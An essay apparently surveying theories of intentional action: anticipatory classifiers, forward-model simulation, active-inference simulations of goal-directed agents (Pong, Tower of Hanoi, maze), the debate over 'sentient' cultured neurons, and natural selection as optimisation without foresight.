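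Castelfranchi describes an anticipatory classifier as a condition that automatically triggers an action plus an expectation. A driver sees the lights of the car in front, presses the brake and expects her own car to slow down. The lights make her press the pedal, and her expectation serves only to check the result. When the car slows as expected, the link between the lights and the pedal grows stronger. She need not be conscious of any of this. Castelfranchi suspects that the same mechanism helps sustain neurotic behaviour, although he says that he is no clinician. A man who is afraid of parties stays at home and feels relieved, and the relief strengthens the habit, even if on reflection he would much rather go out.

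With a true goal, the representation of the result comes first. A man wants to be in Naples tomorrow. He compares this with where he is and, because they differ, looks for something to do about it, such as buying a ticket and getting to the station. Anticipatory classifiers don't make this comparison before they act. Similarly, passengers sometimes press a foot against the floor when the car in front brakes, although they have no pedal and can't slow their own car.

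A learner driver has to decide to stop at a red light, but after a few years the light is enough to make her stop. If an ambulance comes up behind her with its siren on, she has to think about it again. Castelfranchi uses this example to show that an action can shift between deliberate and automatic control. On his strict definition, the practised driver has only something resembling an intention to stop. This conclusion is uncomfortable, because she would surely say that she stopped on purpose. But one can accept his account of the two kinds of control without accepting that only one of them produces intentional actions.

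Castelfranchi counts only some true goals as intentions. A person can want it to be sunny tomorrow, but she can't intend it, because she can't affect the weather. A goal becomes an intention once she has judged that it is possible and won't come about without her, chosen it over competing goals, and made it consistent with her other intentions. She must also believe that she knows how to bring it about or can find out.

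None of this has to happen in words. The philosopher Kathy Wilkes held that only creatures with language can represent goals. Castelfranchi replies that someone who wants to empty a glass can represent that goal as a picture of the empty glass. If he is right, animals without language may have true goals too.

When the world doesn't match an agent's goal, the agent searches for an action, and it can do this in several ways. The man who wants to get to Naples could remember what worked last time or try things until one of them succeeds. He could also work out in advance where each option would take him.

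### Running the models offline

Castelfranchi and Giovanni Pezzulo, a cognitive scientist, have proposed that this last kind of search grew out of the control of bodily movement, and that thinking is largely the control of simulations. In *Grounding Procedural and Declarative Knowledge in Sensorimotor Anticipation*, Pezzulo starts from the brain's use of forward models during a movement to predict its result, which he calls online use. The same models can run offline if the brain holds back the commands to the muscles. It can then use the predicted state as the starting point for another prediction. With the forward model *f* from the ferry example, two steps give *f*(*f*(*s*, *a*₁), *a*₂), the state that would result from doing *a*₁ and then *a*₂. By linking many short predictions in this way, a mechanic can take an engine apart in her head before she starts work on it.

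The word "control" distinguishes thinking from daydreaming. Someone planning a route home keeps her imagined journeys directed at getting home and drops those that lead elsewhere. She can also use simulations to learn things unrelated to her present task. By imagining lifting a cup, she can estimate its weight, which might later help her decide whether it would work as a paperweight.

An experiment by Rosenbaum and colleagues provides some of the evidence that people look ahead while moving. Participants picked up a cylinder that was lying flat and set either its left or its right end down on a target. They chose an overhand or underhand grip depending on which end had to go down, accepting an awkward grip at the start so that their hand would be comfortable at the end. Pezzulo concludes that people predict at least part of the final posture when they plan the movement. The grip clearly depends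 on the final posture, but people have been picking things up and turning them over since infancy, so they could have learned which grip goes with which task without predicting how each grip would end.

Brain imaging also does not settle the larger proposal that thinking reuses the brain systems that control action. Areas that control movement become active when people remember things or understand language, as expected if the proposal is right, but Pezzulo acknowledges that some researchers regard this activity as a by-product that contributes nothing to the thinking. It is also easier to see how simulating movement could help someone plan a route than how it could explain their grasp of an abstract idea such as truth.

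### From proposal to revision

The woman with a ferry to catch shows how a predicted outcome can decide an action. She thinks of two buses and a taxi, predicts when each would get her to the quay, scores the results and boards the earlier bus. During the ride, she compares where the bus is with where she expected it to be by now. If it is far behind, she might change her plan and call the taxi after all, or give up on Saturday and go on Sunday. She might also correct her model, so that next time she allows longer for the same journey.

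Pezzulo describes this as two loops, one inside the other. In the covert loop, an agent tries out imagined actions and settles on a goal. The agent then acts to achieve that goal in the overt loop. What happens during the action feeds back into the covert loop and can change the goal. People sometimes replace part of the imagining with physical action. For example, players of the video game Tetris rotate the falling blocks on the screen, instead of in their heads, to see where they would fit.

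Most actions can turn out in more than one way, so a forward model has to return probabilities as well as outcomes. If *P*(*o* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to outcome *o*, and *V*(*o*) is the value of that outcome, the score for the action is

score(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *s*, *a*) × *V*(*o*).

For each possible action, the agent multiplies the probability of each outcome by its value and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. It doesn't have to do this consciously, or even with numbers, as long as an outcome counts for more when it is more likely or more valuable.

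The rule doesn't say where the list of actions comes from. If the woman had to choose which buses to think about by simulating the results of thinking about each one, she would first have to choose those simulations in the same way, and so on without end. At some point an action has to come to mind without a simulation, perhaps out of habit or because she happens to see a taxi. This is a problem for anyone who says both that every intentional act requires a simulation beforehand and that running a simulation is itself an intentional act. Giving up either claim removes the problem.

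### Two levers

A small example shows what this kind of choice can do that a cached value can't. A rat has two levers, A, which delivers a food pellet with probability 0.8, and B, which delivers sugar with probability 0.9. A pellet is worth 10 to the rat, sugar 6, and nothing 0. The score for A is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and for B it is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. A rat that simulates will press A, and so will a rat that relies on cached values, if long experience has brought its stored scores to 8 and 5.4.

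Then pellets become worthless, perhaps because the rat ate some away from the levers and was sick afterwards. The simulating rat still expects a pellet from lever A, but its score for A is now 0.8 × 0 = 0. It switches to lever B without first getting a bad result from lever A. It can do this because it stores what the lever produces separately from what a pellet is worth. The other rat has stored only the number 8, with nothing to connect that number to pellets, so it keeps pressing A.

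After each press, the second rat adjusts its score by a fraction of the difference between what it got and what it expected. That fraction is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward *r*, the adjustment is

new score = old score + 0.1 × (*r* − old score).

Every press of lever A is now worth 0, whether or not a pellet arrives, so each press lowers the lever's score by a tenth. The score falls from 8 to 7.2, 6.48, 5.83 and then 5.25. The rat switches levers only after the fourth press, when the score is below lever B's 5.4. In outcome devaluation experiments, researchers check whether real animals stop pressing at once or only after more presses.

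A higher learning rate would make the second rat switch levers sooner. At 0.5, one worthless press would lower the score for A from 8 to 4, and the rat would switch to lever B. But even while pellets are still good, lever A fails to deliver one time in five, and a single failure would make the rat leave the better lever. At 0.1, it would take four failures in a row, which has a probability of 0.2⁴, or about one in 600. When the value of pellets changes, the simulating rat doesn't have to choose between switching quickly and ignoring chance failures, because it doesn't have to learn the new score by pressing.

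The simulating rat loses its advantage if the lever changes rather than the value of the pellets. Suppose that pellets are still worth 10, but lever A breaks and never delivers another pellet. The rat still expects a pellet with probability 0.8, and it has to learn from experience that none will come. If it also learns at a rate of 0.1, its estimate falls to 0.72, 0.648, 0.583 and 0.525 over four presses, and the score for lever A drops below 5.4 after the fourth, just as it did for the other rat. A person who heard that the lever was broken could skip those presses, like the traveller who heard the ferry company's announcement.

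## What does fixing an end state add to predicting consequences?

A rat choosing between two levers only has to predict the result of one press. Many goals are more distant, and the first step towards them can seem to lead the wrong way. Someone who is locked out and keeps a spare key in the garden shed has to walk away from her front door to fetch the key. If she judged each step only by how close it brought her to the hall, she would stay on the doorstep.

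In *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023) define intentional behaviour so that an agent that picks its actions by predicting their consequences also needs a fixed end state. The end state may be many steps away, and it rules out some of the things the agent could do now. The paper gives the definition as an equation and simulates agents with and without an end state.

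### Three kinds of behaviour

The definition comes from active inference, a theory associated mainly with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. According to the theory, both perception and action reduce the mismatch between what a creature's model of the world predicts and what the creature senses. The creature can revise the model or act so that its sensations match the predictions.

Friston and colleagues distinguish three kinds of behaviour. Behaviour is reactive if the agent responds without predicting what it will sense as a result. Their examples include reflexes, thermostats, and agents that look up a cached value for each action. Behaviour is "sentient", in their technical sense, if the agent selects it by predicting its sensory consequences. They leave open whether this has anything to do with feeling. Behaviour is intentional if the agent also fixes an end state to reach. They suggest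 that insects might be "sentient" and mammals might be intentional, but they offer no experiments on either.

The line between reactive and "sentient" behaviour is less clear than it looks. One method given as an example of reactive behaviour picks the action whose anticipated state best matches a preferred state. This is hard to reconcile with a definition of reactive behaviour that excludes anticipation, although the method does ignore uncertainty about the agent's current state.

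Another difference is that a "sentient" agent has preferences about outcomes, meaning what it will sense, while an intentional agent intends a *latent state*, a state of the world that it can't observe directly and has to infer. A man who only prefers not to smell smoke can open a window, but if he intends the kitchen fire to be out, he has to deal with the fire itself.

### Expected free energy

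A "sentient" agent gives each action *u* a score called expected free energy, *G*(*u*), and favours actions with low scores. For one step ahead, with slightly simplified symbols,

*G*(*u*) = *D*[*Q*(*o* | *u*) ‖ *P*(*o* | *c*)] − E[ln *Q*(*o* | *s*, *u*)].

The first term is the risk. *Q*(*o* | *u*) is the probability of outcome *o* that the agent predicts if it does *u*, and *P*(*o* | *c*) is the probability it would prefer. *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the predicted and preferred probabilities are. Suppose a lizard's preferences are 0.9 for warm and 0.1 for cold. If it expects a rock to be warm with probability 0.9, its prediction matches its preferences and the risk is 0. If it expects the rock to be equally likely to be warm or cold, the risk is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

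The second term, including its minus sign, is the ambiguity. This is how uncertain the agent would still be about what it would sense if it knew which state *s* it was in. In a burrow where warm and cold draughts are equally likely, the lizard can't predict which it will feel next even if it knows it is in the burrow, and the ambiguity is ln 2, about 0.69. While an agent is still learning, *G* has a further term that lowers the score of actions the agent can learn from.

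Rearranging the terms gives something close to the score in the two-lever example. If an outcome's value is the logarithm of its preferred probability, −*G* is the expected value of the action plus the information the agent expects to gain from it.

The agent then turns its scores into probabilities of acting:

*P*(*u*) = σ(−*G*).

The function σ, called softmax, raises *e* to the power −*G* for each action and divides each result by their total, so the probabilities add up to 1. If one action has a *G* of 1 and the only alternative has a *G* of 3, the agent takes the first with probability 0.88.

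An intentional agent adds a second cost, *H*:

*P*(*u*) = σ(−*G* − *H*).

*H* is zero for an action that keeps the agent on a path to its end state and large for one that doesn't. Suppose the action with a *G* of 1 leads to a dead end, and the agent gives it an *H* of 6.9, which is −ln(1/1000). This raises its total to 7.9, compared with 3 for the alternative, and lowers its probability from 0.88 to less than 0.01. If several actions have an *H* of zero, their relative probabilities still depend only on *G*.

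### Working backwards through a maze

To find *H*, the agent uses backward induction, planning from the end state back to the present. Friston and colleagues illustrate this with a maze of 100 squares, where the agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. The agent is on square 20, and its end state is square 64.

The agent starts with a list that contains only the end state, square 64. It adds every square from which it could reach square 64 in one move, then every square from which it could reach one of those, and so on. After eleven passes, the list contains every square within eleven moves of square 64. Square 20 joins on the twelfth pass, so the shortest path from there takes twelve moves. To choose its next move, the agent heavily penalises any square that isn't on the list from the eleventh pass. The remaining moves all bring it within eleven moves of square 64. After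 moving, it does the same again.

Working backwards takes far less time than listing every possible sequence of twelve moves. With five moves to choose from at each step, there are 5¹², or 244,140,625, sequences. Working backwards, the agent checks at most five moves from each of 100 squares on each pass, which makes at most 6,000 checks over twelve passes.

But this reduction in checks comes from keeping a list of squares, not from working backwards. The 244 million sequences pass through the same 100 squares repeatedly, so a planner that started from square 20 and listed the squares it could already reach would need no more checks than the backward method. The one advantage of the backward list is that the agent can reuse it from a different starting square.

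The method also requires the agent to know every state and which moves connect them. A move counts as possible if its probability is above some threshold, so if the threshold is low, a jump that succeeds one time in ten counts just as climbing a staircase does. Friston and colleagues accept that the method only suits agents with precise goals and precise knowledge of what leads to what.

### Pong, towers and a maze

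The first simulation copies an experiment with living cells, reported in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022). Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues grew neurons from mouse embryos and from human stem cells on chips covered with electrodes, and connected them to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Eight electrodes signalled the position of the ball, and the cells' activity in other areas moved the paddle. The cells received a brief, regular pulse after a hit and four seconds of unpredictable stimulation after a miss. The experiment had 399 sessions, including controls. Rallies became longer over a session in both kinds of culture, but not in the controls, which included chips without cells and cultures that received no information about the ball.

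In the simulation, the board was five units wide and six high. The agent began with no information about how its 30 inputs related to the ball, or that it controlled the paddle. Whenever it missed, all the inputs became random. As it learned that misses led to unpredictable input, this ambiguity gave misses a high *G*, and the agent began to avoid them. After about a minute of simulated time, its rallies lasted one to seven hits, although nobody had rewarded it for hitting the ball.

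On a board eight units wide and four high, the ball travelled further sideways and came back sooner. The agent could avoid a miss only when it was imminent, which was often too late, and its rallies ranged from one to four hits. Friston and colleagues then gave the agent intended states, which were those where the paddle hits the ball. Its rallies reached four to six hits after about a minute, and it was playing fluently by about three minutes. However, their results for the agent without intended states on this board cover only about two minutes, so its rallies might also have become longer with more practice.

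The difference is sharper in the Tower of Hanoi. In this version, four coloured balls sit on three towers in one of 360 possible arrangements, and the agent has to reach a target arrangement by moving one ball at a time. Both agents attempted the same 100 problems, with twelve moves for each. The agent without an end state preferred outcomes that looked like the target, and it solved only problems that needed four moves or fewer. The agent with the target as its end state solved all 100.

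An agent can't rely on resemblance to the target when it has to lift a correctly placed ball to reach the one beneath it. The first move then makes the arrangement less like the target, just as walking to the shed takes the locked-out woman further from her hall.

In the maze, the agent could sense only whether its own square was white or black, and it preferred white. It explored for 256 steps, revisiting no square until it had seen them all, and then received a target. It took a short cut across one black square when its preference for white was mild, but stayed on white and took a longer route of about twenty steps when the preference was strong. Preferences about what happens on the way can therefore limit how an agent reaches its end state. But Friston and colleagues report no results for an agent without an end state on this task, so the maze doesn't show how much difference the end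 state makes.

### An end state or a longer look ahead?

Both Tower of Hanoi agents calculated *G* only one move ahead. But the agent with an end state also had lists that reached up to 64 moves back from the target, while the other agent's only information about what lay beyond its next move was how similar the result looked to the target. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of having an end state from the effect of looking further ahead. An agent that preferred the target arrangement and searched eight moves ahead for it should also solve problems that need eight moves, though it would take longer.

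Friston and colleagues write that an agent whose only preference concerns the final state needs deep planning to show intentional behaviour, and they present backward induction as a way to avoid deep searches. Their results show that fixing an end state reduces the search needed to reach a distant goal, but not that an agent must fix one to intend anything.

Ordinary planning methods can reach distant goals too. Suppose a planner puts a reward of 1 on square 64 and multiplies it by 0.9 for every move needed to reach it. Square 20, which is twelve moves away, has a value of 0.9¹², or 0.28, and a square eleven moves away has a value of 0.9¹¹, or 0.31. If the planner always moves to the neighbouring square with the highest value, it takes a shortest path, as the agent with an end state does.

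Friston and colleagues reply that other methods define goals through rewards or preferred observations, whereas theirs specifies the goal directly as a state. This lets the agent rule out many paths without evaluating them. They also claim that reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns or plans to maximise reward, can't explain "sentient" or intentional behaviour. That claim is hard to accept for the maze, since both methods produce the same route.

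The two agents can behave differently when a second reward is available. If a reward of 0.4 is placed on a square next to square 20, on the side away from the goal, the planner goes there first, because a reward one move away is worth 0.36 to it. The agent with an end state gives the detour a large *H* and keeps going, unless its preference for the extra reward outweighs that penalty. Bratman's conference-goer similarly turns down the weekend in the mountains without weighing it up again. This is probably the best reason to think that an end state adds something to prediction besides speed. But the conference-goer can reconsider if the mountains start to look much better, whereas the simulated agents keep their targets until they reach them.

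### Where the end state comes from

Friston and colleagues choose the simulated agents' end states for them, supplying the target square, the target arrangement and the states that count as hits. They compare this to telling a child what is expected of her. A child who tidies her room because her father asked her to is still tidying it on purpose, so being told what to do doesn't make an action unintentional. But she could have refused, or done something else first, and nothing in the simulations corresponds to that. For Castelfranchi, a goal counts as an intention only if the agent has chosen it over competing goals. If the simulated agents have several end states, they pursue the one that is fewest moves away.

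Friston and colleagues answer that an agent could learn its end states. It might use a higher level of its model to infer its situation and set a suitable end state, and with practice the planning could become habitual. They leave this to later work.

An agent also has to work out which features of its surroundings matter. *What active inference still can't do* (2025) argues that no framework in cognitive science, including active inference, has explained how agents do this. In the simulations, the researchers did much of this work for the agent, for instance by giving it one state for each square of the maze.

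Friston and colleagues write that a baby "could not, by definition, act intentionally", because it has no precise model of latent states and cannot specify an intended one. Many people will find this hard to believe. A ten-month-old who crawls round a sofa to get a ball looks like a counterexample, and Tomasello thinks that children begin to simulate their actions at about that age. Friston and colleagues could reply that this baby's model is already precise enough and that their remark applies to younger babies, but they would then have to say how precise a model intentional action requires.

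They do argue that nobody can form an intention without specifying the outcome with some precision, and that learning tends to make an agent's model precise. The first point is plausible only if "some precision" allows for a good deal of vagueness, since a woman can intend to buy her sister a present without any idea what to buy. Backward induction can handle this by starting from a long list of acceptable end states. It is more doubtful that intentional action requires precise knowledge of what each action will lead to, since a man can turn the key of an old car on purpose when he has no idea whether it will start.

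The equation doesn't require a distant end state, because the agent can calculate *H* just as well for a state one move away. The end state doesn't have to be final either, since the Pong agent returns to its intended states with every hit. The woman who taps the table in the waiting room might fit the definition in the same way, with each tap as an intended state. It is much less likely that she works backwards from the next tap to rule out other movements.

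### The neurons in the dish

Friston and colleagues suggest that the living neurons behaved in a "sentient" but not an intentional way, because they never played as fluently as the simulated agent with intended states. But the neurons' rallies may have been short because they had too little information, not because they had no goal. In Kagan and colleagues' pilot studies, rallies became longer as the electrodes carried more information about the ball.

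Critics argued more about the word "sentient" than about the results. Kagan and colleagues had defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), thirty researchers objected to the claim that the cells displayed intelligent and sentient behaviour. Tara Spires-Jones, in a comment for the Science Media Centre, admired the experiment but described the cells' behaviour as simple circuit responses.

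Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had meant "sentience" in a deflationary, technical sense. In the same literature, "surprise" means a mathematical quantity and "belief" means a probability distribution. Kagan and colleagues recommended that future papers include glossaries, and *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* has one.

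Defining "sentient" in a glossary doesn't stop other people from reading it differently. *Conscious active inference I*, a paper from the same field, uses it as a synonym for "conscious". In *Playing Brains*, the ethicists Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023) followed the neuroscientific assumptions behind the dish experiment and concluded that systems of this kind might be made to suffer.

Even under the technical definition, the cells are "sentient" only if they select their activity by predicting its consequences, and it is unclear whether they do. A post on the science blog The NESS (2022) offers a simpler explanation, in which the cells fire at random and predictable stimulation reinforces whatever firing moved the paddle the right way. Friston and colleagues reject explanations by reward because nobody knows what a culture of neurons finds rewarding. But if regular pulses strengthen the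 activity that came before them, they work like a reward. A simulated agent that predicts consequences produces similar rallies, which shows that prediction could explain the result but doesn't establish that the cells use it.

Other experiments suggest that cultured neurons can do something like inference. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* describes studies in which rat neurons received mixtures of two signals and came to respond selectively to one or the other. This is evidence that the neurons can separate the causes of their input, which is different from predicting the effects of their own activity.

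The journal version of the simulation paper, *Active Inference and Intentional Behavior*, appeared in 2025. It keeps the three kinds of behaviour but uses more cautious wording. The 2023 abstract described cultures that "spontaneously learn to play Pong", while the 2025 abstract says that they "modulated activity to improve gameplay".

### Reading agency off a model

Active inference researchers haven't always required an end state for behaviour to count as intentional. *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness* (Friston, Wiese and Hobson, 2020) described intentional behaviour in terms of beliefs about the consequences of action and the choices that follow from them. By 2023, researchers in the field classed such behaviour as only "sentient", not intentional.

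A more recent proposal, also co-authored by Friston, again requires no end state. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, want to use such models to judge how much agency an AI system has. Following Davidson, they require that its actions be intentional, meaning grounded in its beliefs and desires. They also require that the actions follow rationally from its understanding of the world, and that an observer be able to explain them by its internal states. In an active inference model, the beliefs are probabilities of hidden states and the desires are preferences about observations. The Tower of Hanoi agent that failed beyond four moves has both, so it would count as acting intentionally.

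To compare degrees of agency, Wilson and colleagues use empowerment, the most information that an agent's choice of action could carry about what it will observe next. If three actions reliably lead to three different observations, empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If every action leads to the same observation, it is zero. They apply the measure to a simulated T-shaped maze, where the agent can look at a cue or go left or right, towards cheese or a shock. They alter the agent's model to produce versions with no, intermediate and high agency, and empowerment differs between these levels.

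Empowerment measures how much an agent could affect what it observes, and an agent could have such effects without aiming at anything. Someone pressing lift buttons at random has as much empowerment as someone going to the fourth floor, because both have the same buttons available.

The test of rationality has a different weakness. Wilson and colleagues hold that an active inference agent always chooses rationally given its model, so any odd behaviour must come from mistaken beliefs or unusual preferences. Almost any behaviour will pass this test if both can be adjusted freely enough. A man who carries an umbrella may think rain is likely, or he may think it unlikely and hate getting wet. Researchers can look up a simulated agent's beliefs and preferences because they wrote its model. If somebody else built the system on other principles, they would have to fit a model to its behaviour, and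 several models with different beliefs and preferences might fit equally well.

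## How does natural selection reach results without aiming at them?

A researcher with enough freedom to adjust beliefs and preferences could find a set that fits natural selection too. Natural selection has given fish streamlined bodies and given cacti spines that keep grazing animals away, as if it wanted fish to swim fast and cacti to survive. People often talk this way. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, notes that popular culture has a "mother nature" who chooses the best traits and discards the worst.

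Natural selection can produce fast fish without aiming for them or predicting that slow ones will be eaten. A result can therefore suit its use extremely well without anyone having intended it. Some researchers think human planning is the same process happening in the head, so it matters which steps lack foresight.

### Variation, selection and inheritance

Natural selection occurs when the members of a population differ, the differences affect how many offspring they leave, and the offspring tend to resemble their parents. Suppose a field contains 900 green beetles and 100 brown ones. Birds find the green ones more easily, so a green beetle leaves one surviving offspring on average and a brown beetle leaves 1.1. After 50 generations, about 93% of the beetles are brown, although no beetle tried to be brown and nothing compared the two colours.

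When new variants keep appearing, small improvements accumulate. Richard Dawkins illustrated this in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) with a computer program that had to produce the line "Methinks it is like a weasel". A monkey typing 28 characters at random from 26 letters and a space would get it right about once in 10⁴⁰ attempts. Dawkins's program started from a random string, copied it many times with occasional errors, kept the copy most like the target and repeated the process. On its first run, it reached the target in 43 generations.

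Dawkins warned that the program is misleading in one way, because it compares every copy with a distant target and evolution has none. Half of the line from *Hamlet* survives in the program because it will later become the whole line, but an early, simple eye survives only if it already helps its owner to see.

No step therefore involves foresight. New variants arise whether or not they will help, selection depends on how well they do now rather than on what they might lead to, and inheritance passes on what has already done well. In *Without Miracles*, a book about selection theories, Gary Cziko writes that natural selection "removed all smartness from the process" of adaptation, whereas an earlier naturalistic theory had left some in without explaining where it came from.

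### What "blind" means

The psychologist Donald Campbell called the general process "blind variation and selective retention". He restated his 1960 account in his last paper, published after his death in Evolution and Cognition (1997). The process needs a source of variation, a consistent way of selecting, and a way of preserving what it selects. Campbell thought every genuine increase in knowledge and every improvement in how well a system fits its surroundings depended on it. In acquired immunity, one of his examples, the body makes many different molecules and then mass-produces the few that happen to disable a toxin.

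His argument for blindness is that wise anticipation uses only knowledge somebody already has. Learning something really new means going beyond what one can foresee, and there the attempts that succeed start as blind as the ones that fail. A man looking for the way out of an unfamiliar building may try four doors. The fourth leads outside, but he had no better reason to try it than the other three.

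Variation can be blind even when some variants are more likely than others. A loaded die usually lands on six, but not because a player needs a six. Similarly, some changes to DNA are much more common than others for chemical reasons, but a mutation doesn't become more likely because it would be useful. In *Evolutionary Chance Mutation*, Merlin (2010) reports that biologists usually agree that mutations happen by chance with respect to adaptation, and she defends that consensus. *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited* attributes some of the long dispute about Campbell's theory to people confusing undirected variation with variation in which every option is equally likely.

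Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück published the classic test in 1943. They grew many small cultures of bacteria separately, then exposed each one to a virus that kills most bacteria. If contact with the virus had made some cells resistant, the cultures should have had similar numbers of survivors. Instead, many cultures had few or no survivors, and a few cultures had very large numbers. Resistance that arose at different times before the bacteria met the virus would produce this pattern, because the earliest mutants would have had the most time to multiply. Biologists have since found that bacteria under stress can mutate faster, but this mostly gives them more mutations of every kind, including harmful ones.

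Campbell himself left the word vague. According to Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, he gave examples and criteria instead of a definition, and later tried to replace "blind" with "unjustified". Simonton, for decades the theory's main advocate in psychology, admits that his own earlier work wrongly treated "blind" as "random". He now measures how sighted an idea is by

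*s* = *p* × *u* × *v*.

Here *p* is the initial probability that the person comes up with the idea, *u* is how useful it turns out to be, and *v* is how much the person knew about its usefulness beforehand. All three run from 0 to 1. A caretaker who knows which key opens the cellar scores 1 on each, so *s* is 1. A visitor who always tries the biggest key first, and happens to be right, also has a *p* and *u* of 1. But his *v* is 0, so *s* is 0, and his choice is completely blind even though it was completely predictable. Simonton intends the measure for people's ideas, but a common mutation that happens to be useful is much like the visitor's choice.

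### Reasons that nobody has in mind

William Paley argued in 1802 that living things must have a designer, just as a watch must have a watchmaker. Dawkins replied in *The Blind Watchmaker* that natural selection fills the watchmaker's role without any plan or foresight.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett added that selection can produce reasons that nobody represents, which he called "free-floating rationales". For example, a newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. The reason is that the eggs contain rivals for the food its foster parents bring, though neither the chick nor its ancestors knew this. The reason still explains the behaviour, because cuckoos that got rid of the eggs were better fed and left more offspring.

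A reason of this kind is a function. It isn't a reason in Davidson's sense, because the cuckoo chick has no belief about rivals that could cause it to push. Something inside the chick, perhaps the feel of an egg against its back, does make it push, but that cause isn't the reason Dennett describes.

The condition a behaviour maintains can differ from the benefit that explains why it evolved. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) discusses plankton that move up and down in the water each day. Experiments with artificial light suggest that they are keeping the light around them roughly constant, but the behaviour probably evolved because of a benefit correlated with light, such as avoiding predators. Someone who assumed that this benefit was the plankton's goal would wrongly predict how they move under a lamp.

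Dennett wouldn't draw a firm line between the cuckoo's reasons and a person's. He thinks we can only ask whether it is useful to explain a creature's behaviour by beliefs and desires, not whether it really has them. Okasha grants that there may be no sharp boundary, but points out that a distinction with borderline cases can still have clear cases on each side. The cuckoo and the woman who looks up the tides seem to be clear cases.

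### Crossing a valley

The difference between selection and planning is easiest to see when an improvement requires a harmful step first. Suppose a type of bacterium has a fitness of 1.0, where fitness is the average number of surviving offspring. One mutation lowers this to 0.9. A second mutation is useless by itself, but a bacterium with both has a fitness of 1.2. Biologists call the dip in between a fitness valley.

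A planner who could choose the mutations would run a forward model two steps ahead, see that the second step leads to 1.2, and accept 0.9 at the first. After one generation at each level, the line would have grown by a factor of 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so it would already be ahead of bacteria that stayed at 1.0.

Selection acts on the first mutation's current effect. If 100 out of 1,000 bacteria carry it, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers falls by a tenth every generation, and after 22 generations it is about a tenth of its starting value. The fitness of 1.2 makes no difference, because no bacterium has it yet.

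Large populations sometimes cross such valleys anyway. Suppose each mutation happens once in a million births. New carriers of the first mutation keep appearing while selection removes them, so at any time about one bacterium in 100,000 carries it. In a population of a billion, that makes 10,000 carriers, and about once in 100 generations one of their offspring also gets the second mutation. That bacterium has a fitness of 1.2 but can easily die out by chance. On standard assumptions, its line has nearly a one in three chance of lasting, so the population should cross the valley after something like 300 generations, which may take bacteria only a few weeks. A population of 10,000 would take about 30 million generations by the same calculation. Very small populations can cross in another way, because the harmful mutation can spread by chance alone.

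None of this requires foresight. The billion bacteria reach a fitness of 1.2 because a few of them are always at 0.9, one mutation away. Being that close to 1.2 doesn't help those few survive.

An agent with a goal in mind can also fail to cross a valley. The agent that preferred arrangements resembling its target failed at the harder Tower of Hanoi problems because it wouldn't make moves that first reduced the resemblance. Campbell noticed the same weakness in Logic Theorist, an early theorem-proving program that kept the steps that brought it closer to the desired formula. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020), he says it missed "roundabout solutions requiring initial decrease in similarity". To cross a valley on purpose, an agent has to look far enough ahead or work backward from the goal.

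### What selecting and predicting lead to

In *Optimisation*, Douglas warns that people who mistake selective optimisation for predictive optimisation will expect too much of the products of selection.

Traits produced by natural selection can't be expected to cope with new circumstances. A hacker who finds one way into a system blocked will look for another, because she is still trying to get in. Human appetites, by contrast, evolved when sugar and fat were scarce, and they now lead people to eat enough ice cream to damage their hearts. If people had evolved to predict what would help them leave descendants, and to want that, their tastes should have changed along with the food supply.

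This is too simple as a general rule. A predictor also goes wrong when its model is wrong, like the rat that kept expecting pellets from a broken lever. And some products of selection cope very well with novelty. The immune system can fight viruses that none of a person's ancestors met, because it runs its own selective process inside the body. How well something copes depends on the mechanism that selection produced, so knowing that it evolved isn't enough to tell. Douglas accepts part of this point, since he says all predictive optimisers came from selection.

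Another mistake is to see intentions where there are none. Douglas's example is the political extremist who believes that somebody designed the system to stop ordinary people from owning a house. The extremist may be right that the system is remarkably effective at keeping people from buying, but wrong that anyone designed it that way. An onlooker might make the same mistake about a benefit, by thinking that the villagers who boil their water for tea do so as a health policy.

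A custom can be well designed even if nobody can explain the design. A traditional way of preparing food may remove a poison that the cooks have never heard of. Douglas suggests estimating how much selection a custom has been through before giving it up. A custom that hundreds of villages have tried over centuries probably deserves more caution than one that a single family started last year.

The two kinds of optimisation can also contain each other. One reader of the essay gives the example of an art contest. The organiser predicts that a contest will find good paintings, the contest selects some, and the artists who enter have tried to predict what the judges will like.

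### Other ways to draw the line

In his essay *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski draws a different distinction. In what he calls selection, an optimiser can produce many candidates, evaluate each one and keep the best. In control, it has only one run, and every action changes the situation it faces next. For example, a cook who makes twenty small soups and serves the best one is selecting, while a cook who only has time to make one pot is controlling, because she can't take out salt she has already added.

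Demski's distinction between selection and control depends on whether a process can tolerate failed candidates. Either kind of process can work with or without prediction. A thermostat controls without predicting, while the woman travelling to the island has only one Saturday, so she uses predictions to control what happens. She is also selecting when she compares the buses in her head, because she can imagine missing the ferry as often as she likes. Natural selection is mainly selection in this sense, although it can't bring back an extinct type. The distinction bears more on the resources a search needs than on whether anything was intended.

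Choosing can also be split into proposing candidates, promoting some over others, and acting on the result. A reflex has only one candidate, so there is nothing to promote. In natural selection, mutation and inheritance supply many candidates, and differences in reproduction promote some over others, though the result is usually a mixture in new proportions instead of a single winner. By this standard, evolution is more like deliberation than a reflex is. Since nothing in evolution intends the outcome, proposing and promoting candidates can't be enough for intention. It may not be necessary either, because a person can do the only thing that comes to mind and still do it on purpose.

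The split also shows that even a planner with an excellent forward model will miss the best option if nothing proposes it, which discussions of prediction tend to obscure. The woman can't choose a taxi if she never thinks of one. Natural selection has the same limit, since a population can't keep a mutation that never occurs.

### Could evolution have a goal?

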